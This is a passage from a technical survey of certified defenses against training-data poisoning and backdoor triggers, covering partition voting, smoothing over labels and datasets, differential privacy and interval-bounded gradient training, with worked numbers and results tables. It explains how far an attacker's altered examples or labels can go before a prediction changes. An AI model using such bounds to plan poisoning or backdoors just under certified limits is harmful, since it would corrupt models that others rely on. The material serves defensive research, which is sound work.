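*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds noise to the training pictures. The smoothing theorem still applies because it holds for any function, including one that trains a network on a dataset and then uses it to classify $x$. If an attacker changes each training picture $i$ by $\delta_i$, the most frequent answer stays the same as long as $\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2}$ is below the usual smoothing radius $R$. In this radius, $p_A$ and $p_B$ now bound the shares of the trained networks that choose the top class and the runner-up.

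Each noisy copy is now a whole dataset, and each vote requires training a network on it. The usual 100,000 votes would take almost two years on one machine if each training run took ten minutes. With 1,000 runs and $\alpha = 0.001$, even if all the networks agree, the certified radius is only about $2.5\sigma$. Weber and colleagues can compute the result of the vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but for deep networks they have to train many models.

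The guarantee also holds only if the combined change to all the training pictures is smaller than the radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is again 0.64. If an attacker alters 100 pictures equally, the change to each must be below 0.064. Turning a single black pixel white changes a colour picture by 1.73, so a one-pixel trigger of this kind in one training picture exceeds the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover changed labels either, because it compares datasets with and without the triggers but with the same labels.

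Even when the guarantee applies, it covers only the vote of the whole ensemble, not any single network in it or the network that the developer would have got by training once without noise. To benefit from the guarantee, the developer has to store all the networks and run each one for every prediction.

### What stays fixed

Certificates for a single training run also assume that parts of the training procedure stay fixed. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues assume that training uses the same initial weights, order of examples and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size, batch size and number of updates) for every dataset in the perturbation set. If an attacker replaces an example, the new one takes the old one's place in the order. The exact method described above also assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed order, and Sosnin and colleagues write that earlier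 methods, including *FullCert* and *MIBP-Cert*, do the same. The guarantee therefore holds for one random seed, the number from which a program generates the initial weights and the order of the data.

The attacker may know the seed, so the proof doesn't depend on keeping it secret. But the proof does not apply if someone trains the network again with another seed, even on clean data. For example, the one-weight model could train with steps of 0.1, once on each of two examples with input 1, one labelled 1 and the other labelled 0. Starting from zero, the weight ends at 0.09 if the example labelled 1 comes first and at 0.10 if it comes second. If a prediction changes when the weight passes 0.095, the two orders give different predictions. Sosnin and colleagues note that their framework could relax such assumptions, but this would require more computation and give looser bounds.

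Poisoned data can also influence the trained network through the choice of hyperparameters. Developers often try several step sizes and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, or stop training when that accuracy no longer improves. If an attacker can alter the training data or the held-out data, the developer may choose a different step size or stop at a different update. A proof for a fixed step size and number of updates doesn't cover this, even if it covers every change the attacker could make to the training data.

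## Certificates that cover training, and what they cost

Researchers have two ways to prove that altered training data could not have changed a prediction. They can redesign the learner so that each training example affects only a small part of the system, or they can follow an ordinary training run and bound the weights after every update. The first currently gives much stronger guarantees, but it requires the developer to deploy a different kind of model.

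### One vote per part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each part and combines the networks' predictions by vote. A hash function, such as the sum of an image's pixel values modulo $k$, assigns each example to a part. Because this assignment depends only on the example itself, adding or deleting one example does not move the others. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects the training of only one network and can change at most one vote.

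Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other classes. The most harmful insertion turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After nine insertions the vote is tied at 21 each. Ties go to the class with the lower number, which is "cat" in CIFAR-10, so the prediction survives. A tenth insertion makes it 20 to 22. The prediction is thus certified against nine insertions or deletions. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $v_c$ votes, the certificate covers

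$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(v_{c'} + \mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so nine changes cover only four replacements.

The networks can have any size and design, because the proof only requires each one to be a fixed function of the examples in its part. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples before training and fixing the random seed. If a developer chooses each network's step size by a fixed rule that uses only that network's part of the data, the certificate covers this choice too.

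The certificate applies only to the vote, and an attacker may completely control any single network. It also gives some protection against backdoors. If the vote on a picture with a trigger is certified, training on clean data would have led to the same answer. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this helps only if the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained on clean data.

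### What partitioning costs

At most $k/2$ changes can be certified, so strong guarantees need many parts, which leaves each network few examples to learn from. The next table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results, with accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%. In the rows for changed labels, the attacker can't alter the pictures, so every network can use features learned from all the unlabelled pictures.

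| Dataset and attack | Parts | One network | Vote | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | – |
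| CIFAR-10, changed labels | 50 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels | 1,000 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 |

For handwritten digits, the networks' majority vote is accurate even when each network is wrong half the time, and the guarantee covers changes to almost 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it covers changes to only 9 of 50,000 pictures, or about 0.02%, and ordinary accuracy falls to 70%. Using more parts makes the results worse, because the networks become too inaccurate to produce clear majorities. The much better results for changed labels depend on features that the attacker could not influence.

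Training many networks need not take longer than training one, since each is trained on only its share of the data. Wang and Feizi also made the networks narrower, dividing the width of every layer by $\sqrt{k}$. On a 64 × 64-pixel version of ImageNet, training 16 such networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-width network, but classifying 50,000 pictures took 78 seconds instead of 14. With 16 votes, however, a certificate can cover at most eight changes to the training set of 1.28 million pictures.

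Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, cut the data into smaller pieces and train each network on several of them. Each piece goes to more than one network, so the training sets overlap. This raised the share of certified CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 3.9 percentage points without lowering ordinary accuracy.

Bagging, an older technique, trains each network on a random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves a certificate for it, based on the observation that if few examples are poisoned, most samples contain none of them. If 10 of 50,000 examples are poisoned and each network trains on 1,000 random draws, about 82% of the networks train only on clean data. The certificate applies to the vote of networks trained on all possible samples.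 A developer can only estimate that vote from a limited number of networks, so the certificate holds with a stated probability. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates for their own method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Smoothing over labels and datasets

Randomised smoothing can also certify a learner if the noise goes into the training data. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld and three co-authors flip each training label with probability $q$, train a classifier on the result and ask which answer is most frequent over all possible flips. As with noise on pictures, a clear majority survives small changes. For two classes, if the winning class has a share $p$ of the votes, the answer stays the same for up to

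$$r = \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

changed labels, rounded down. With $p = 0.99$, flipping 40% of the labels certifies 19 changes, while flipping 10% certifies none. But a classifier trained with 40% wrong labels will seldom reach that share of the votes. An exact count in place of this formula certifies about twice as many changes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use least-squares regression on fixed features, so they don't have to train a new classifier for every set of noisy labels. The score of a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, and a standard inequality bounds how often random label flips push this sum across the decision threshold. The resulting certificates hold with certainty.

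On the dog and fish pictures from the previous section, the attack on the undefended classifier needed to change at most 23 of the 1,800 labels for almost every test picture. Against 23 changes, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 changed labels, less than half the number of changes that partitioning later tolerated. The certificate covers only the majority answer of a linear classifier on fixed features, not a deep network whose features were learned from the labels.

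RAB, described in the previous section, adds noise to the training pictures instead, and its guarantees cover only small changes. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate in an early version of RAB covered a total change of two pixels across 13,007 pictures of digits.

### Guarantees from differential privacy

Differential privacy, the source of the first smoothing guarantee, also applies to training. A private training method typically clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the updates. Let $A(D)$ be the random result of training on the dataset $D$. Under the strictest version of differential privacy, replacing one example in $D$ multiplies the probability of any outcome of $A(D)$ by at most $e^\beta$, and replacing $n$ examples multiplies it by at most $e^{n\beta}$.

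This limits poisoning as well. Suppose training on the received data produces a model that answers "cat" with probability $p_A$. After $n$ replacements, the probability of any other answer is at most $e^{n\beta}(1 - p_A)$, so "cat" remains the most likely answer as long as

$$n < \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1 - p_A)}.$$

For $p_A = 0.9$, this allows 16 replacements if $\beta = 0.1$, but only one if $\beta = 1$. Strong privacy needs a lot of noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

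The guarantee concerns the probability that a randomized training run produces a model that gives a particular answer. A single run may produce a model that answers differently, and estimating $p_A$ requires many runs. Sosnin and colleagues describe the poisoning guarantees obtained in this way as statistical and limited to certain scenarios.

### Abstract Gradient Training, step by step

Ensembles and added noise both change which model the developer deploys. *Abstract Gradient Training*, which Sosnin and colleagues presented in full in November 2025, certifies a single network trained by gradient descent. The method encloses the reachable parameter set in a box, with one interval per weight. The starting weights are known, so the first intervals have zero width. Each update then takes four steps:

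1. For every example in the batch, interval arithmetic bounds the network's outputs, with intervals for the weights and, if the attacker can alter the example, for its pixels or label.
2. The program bounds the slope of the loss and propagates this bound back through the layers. This gives an interval for each example's gradient with respect to each weight.
3. It combines these intervals into a bound on the batch's average gradient, assuming that the attacker altered the worst $n$ examples.
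4. It subtracts the step size times the average gradient from the weight, using interval arithmetic.

The third step is new compared with certifying a finished network. For each example $i$ and weight, let $u_i$ be the highest possible gradient if the attacker leaves the example alone, and $\tilde{u}_i$ the highest if the attacker alters it. Even $u_i$ allows for poisoning in earlier batches, because that has already widened the weight intervals. For a batch of $b$ examples, the highest possible average is

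$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} u_i + \text{the } n \text{ largest values of } (\tilde{u}_i - u_i)\right).$$

Take a batch of four examples with these bounds for one weight:

| Example | $u_i$ | $\tilde{u}_i$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the attacker can alter one example, altering the second raises the average gradient the most, to $(0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.4$. Assuming that all four are altered would give 0.525. With the average of 0.4 and a step size of 0.1, the lower end of the weight's interval falls by 0.04. The same calculation with the lowest gradients gives the new upper end.

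An attacker who can replace examples with anything could produce arbitrarily large gradients. Sosnin and colleagues therefore change training slightly in this case, by clipping every gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. To calculate the upper bound on the average gradient, they remove the $n$ lowest gradients and add $n$ gradients equal to $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$ and one replacement in the same batch, the highest average is $(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.5$.

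For simplicity, the bounds allow for $n$ altered examples in every batch. The guarantee for the whole dataset still covers only $n$ altered examples in total, because any larger number could all be in the same batch.

After the last update, the program runs a test input through the network with the final weight intervals. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction has a training-time certificate. The whole procedure usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The guarantee holds only for the initial weights and order of examples used in that run.

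### How much the intervals certify

*FullCert*, published in 2024, uses the same kind of interval training against a different attacker, who can slightly change every value of every training example and of the test input. With networks trained from scratch and changes of at most 0.001 per value, Lorenz and colleagues certified 75% of test points on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interleaving half circles. They certified 60% on telling handwritten ones from sevens, with changes of at most 0.0001, about a fortieth of a brightness step. A network that always gave the same answer would be robust to any attack and right about half the time on either task. Starting from networks trained on 100 trusted examples gave better results, because less training remained to be bounded.

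Fine-tuning suits the method better than training from scratch because only a few layers change and the batches can be large. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small network on retinal scans, then fine-tuned only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed a disease missing from the original training data. About 600 of the 3,000 scans of the new disease in each batch could be mislabelled before the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy without fine-tuning. If the attacker altered pixel values instead, changes of slightly more than 0.02 to about 500 scans were enough to lower the certified accuracy to that level.

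For handwritten digits with changed training labels, Sosnin and colleagues compared their certified accuracy with Levine and Feizi's published results. Levine and Feizi's partitioning method, which used 3,000 networks, gave stronger guarantees at every number of changed labels. Sosnin and colleagues estimated that training these networks took about 20 hours, while their own method, interval training, needed a few seconds. Levine and Feizi reported 0.16 minutes per network for this experiment, or about eight hours in total, and many of the networks can train at the same time. Still, partitioning requires storing all 3,000 networks and running them for every prediction, which interval training avoids. Interval training did better than label smoothing when few labels were changed.

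### Following the whole run exactly

Optimisation programs can preserve the dependencies between weights that interval arithmetic discards. A mixed-integer program can encode each ReLU in the forward pass exactly, as in exact verification, and reuse the ReLU's on/off variable as its derivative in the backward pass. The program also contains products of unknown weights and activations, which make it harder to solve.

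*MIBP-Cert* solves such programs for one update at a time and passes the weights to the next update as a box. *Abstract Gradient Training* also allows programs that cover several updates or the whole run. Sosnin and colleagues compared the options by training a linear classifier with ten weights for 14 updates on 128 half-moon points, where the attacker could change one label. The table shows the total width of the ten final weight intervals, with the computing time in brackets.

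| Updates per program | Intervals | Linear program | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2.2 s) | 311.3 (66 s) | 198.5 (290 s) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (86 s) | 52.2 (54,634 s) |
| 14 (all) | – | 207.7 (157 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

Solving each update exactly removes less than half of the width, because the box between updates discards the links. Most of the improvement comes from covering the whole run in one program. This program was also much faster than the one for five updates at a time, where many of the smaller problems probably reached their one-hour limits.

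Changing one label can produce only 128 poisoned datasets, so the researchers could check the result by training on all of them. Both ends of every interval matched a weight that one of the label changes produced. But the ten intervals together also allow combinations of weights that no single change produces, so a few robust test points remain uncertified.

Sosnin and colleagues removed this last gap in February 2026 with the exact method from the previous section, which includes the test predictions in the same program. Every solution the solver finds is a working attack, and its bound on the best possible attack is a certificate. When the strongest attack found reaches that bound, the result is exact. The three datasets had 80, 100 and 320 training points. The limit of five changed labels applies to the 100-point half-moon dataset, which has about 75 million ways to choose five labels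 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

For six or more changes, the solver's bound was still a valid certificate but no longer exact. The earlier interval and one-update methods certified nothing on any of the three datasets. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' small size, which gives each altered example a large influence. Nobody has yet applied the exact method to a deep network, so it is useful mainly for measuring how much other methods lose.

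### One poisoned dataset for all test inputs

Most of these certificates, like those for finished networks, cover one test input at a time. When Levine and Feizi report a certified accuracy of 50% at nine insertions or deletions, the attacker may choose a different nine for each test picture. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset, and the model trained on it then classifies every picture. If $F_D(x)$ is the prediction for $x$ after training on $D$, the largest number of predictions that one poisoned dataset can change satisfies

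$$\max_{D'} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{F_{D'}(x) \neq F_D(x)\} \;\leq\; \sum_{x} \max_{D'} \mathbf{1}\{F_{D'}(x) \neq F_D(x)\},$$

where $D'$ ranges over the permitted datasets. Counting the inputs without a certificate gives at least the right-hand side. A collective certificate bounds the left-hand side directly.

Collective and per-input certificates can differ even with five networks. Suppose the networks vote on three test inputs, and networks 1, 2 and 3 form the majority on the first input, 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and 1, 4 and 5 on the third. An attacker who controls one network in a majority can overturn that three-to-two vote, so none of the three predictions can be certified on its own. But no network belongs to all three majorities, so one poisoned network can change at most two predictions. A collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one prediction survives, but not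 which one.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) develops collective certificates for votes among networks trained on samples of the data. They are tighter than certificates for single inputs but take more computation, because they cannot treat the attacker's choices for different inputs separately. The exact method of February 2026 is also collective, since its program counts the errors that a single poisoned dataset causes across the whole test set.

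Which kind is more useful depends on what the model decides. An operator who wants to know how badly an attack could damage a spam filter needs the collective number. But Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the population isn't enough for decisions about loans or parole, because it doesn't identify which individuals an attacker could harm.

### From one dataset to a distribution

Even a collective certificate applies only to one training set and one list of test inputs. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses the same weight intervals to bound the expected generalisation gap, the average difference between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on the training examples.

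Stability links training certificates to generalization. It is how much replacing one training example can change the loss on an example. A model tends to do better on an example it has trained on only because that example influenced training, so the expected gap between training and test loss can't exceed the average stability over random datasets. Classical theory bounds stability for all datasets at once, which requires strong assumptions about the loss. Abstract Gradient Training can bound the stability $s(D)$ for the developer's dataset $D$, but training could be less stable on other datasets from the same source.

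Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore use a smoothed version, an idea that they take from differential privacy:

$$\bar{s}(D) = \max_{D'} \; s(D')\, e^{-\lambda d(D, D')}.$$

Here $D'$ ranges over all datasets of the same size, $d(D, D')$ counts the examples in which the two differ, and $\lambda > 0$ sets how quickly the influence of distant datasets fades. Replacing one example changes every distance by at most one, so it changes $\bar{s}$ by a factor of at most $e^\lambda$. A quantity that no single example can change much rarely strays far from its average, so the value on one dataset says something about the average over all of them. For $N$ training examples, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $D$, the expected gap is at most

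$$\bar{s}(D)\, \exp\left(\lambda\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{N\lambda^2}{8}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{N}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any $N$.

A few runs of Abstract Gradient Training are enough to compute $\bar{s}(D)$, without finding the stability of every possible dataset separately. A run that allows $r$ replacements bounds the stability of every dataset within $r - 1$ replacements of $D$. Another run, which allows all the examples to be replaced, bounds the stability of the remaining datasets. For example, take $N = 10{,}000$, so that $\lambda = 0.01$, and suppose the run for 500 replacements gives a bound of 0.05 and the run for all replacements gives a bound of 10. From 500 replacements onwards, the second bound contributes at most $10\,e^{-5} \approx 0.067$. This is larger than 0.05, so the expected gap is at most about $3.9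 \times 0.067 \approx 0.26$.

The main condition is that the loss is bounded for every model that training could produce from any dataset. The method checks this instead of assuming it. Clipping the gradients helps because it limits how far each weight can move in one update to the step size times $\kappa$. The theorem also assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the randomness of training is fixed independently of the data.

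Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested their bounds on half-moon data, handwritten digits, ImageNet and a final layer trained on top of language models to recognise hate speech. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier provably valid ones. They were also competitive with numerical approximations, some of which fell below the true gap and so were not valid bounds. As with other interval methods, the bounds loosened in deeper networks and longer training runs.

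The theorem bounds an average over training sets, so the gap for a particular trained model may be larger. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker only sketch a looser bound for that case. The version of the bound that averages over new examples needs a separate validation set in practice, but a developer with such a set can estimate the model's loss directly. That version is therefore more useful for describing the training algorithm than for checking one model. The bound also doesn't extend the poisoning guarantees to new data, because a dataset altered by an attacker is no longer an independent sample from the distribution.
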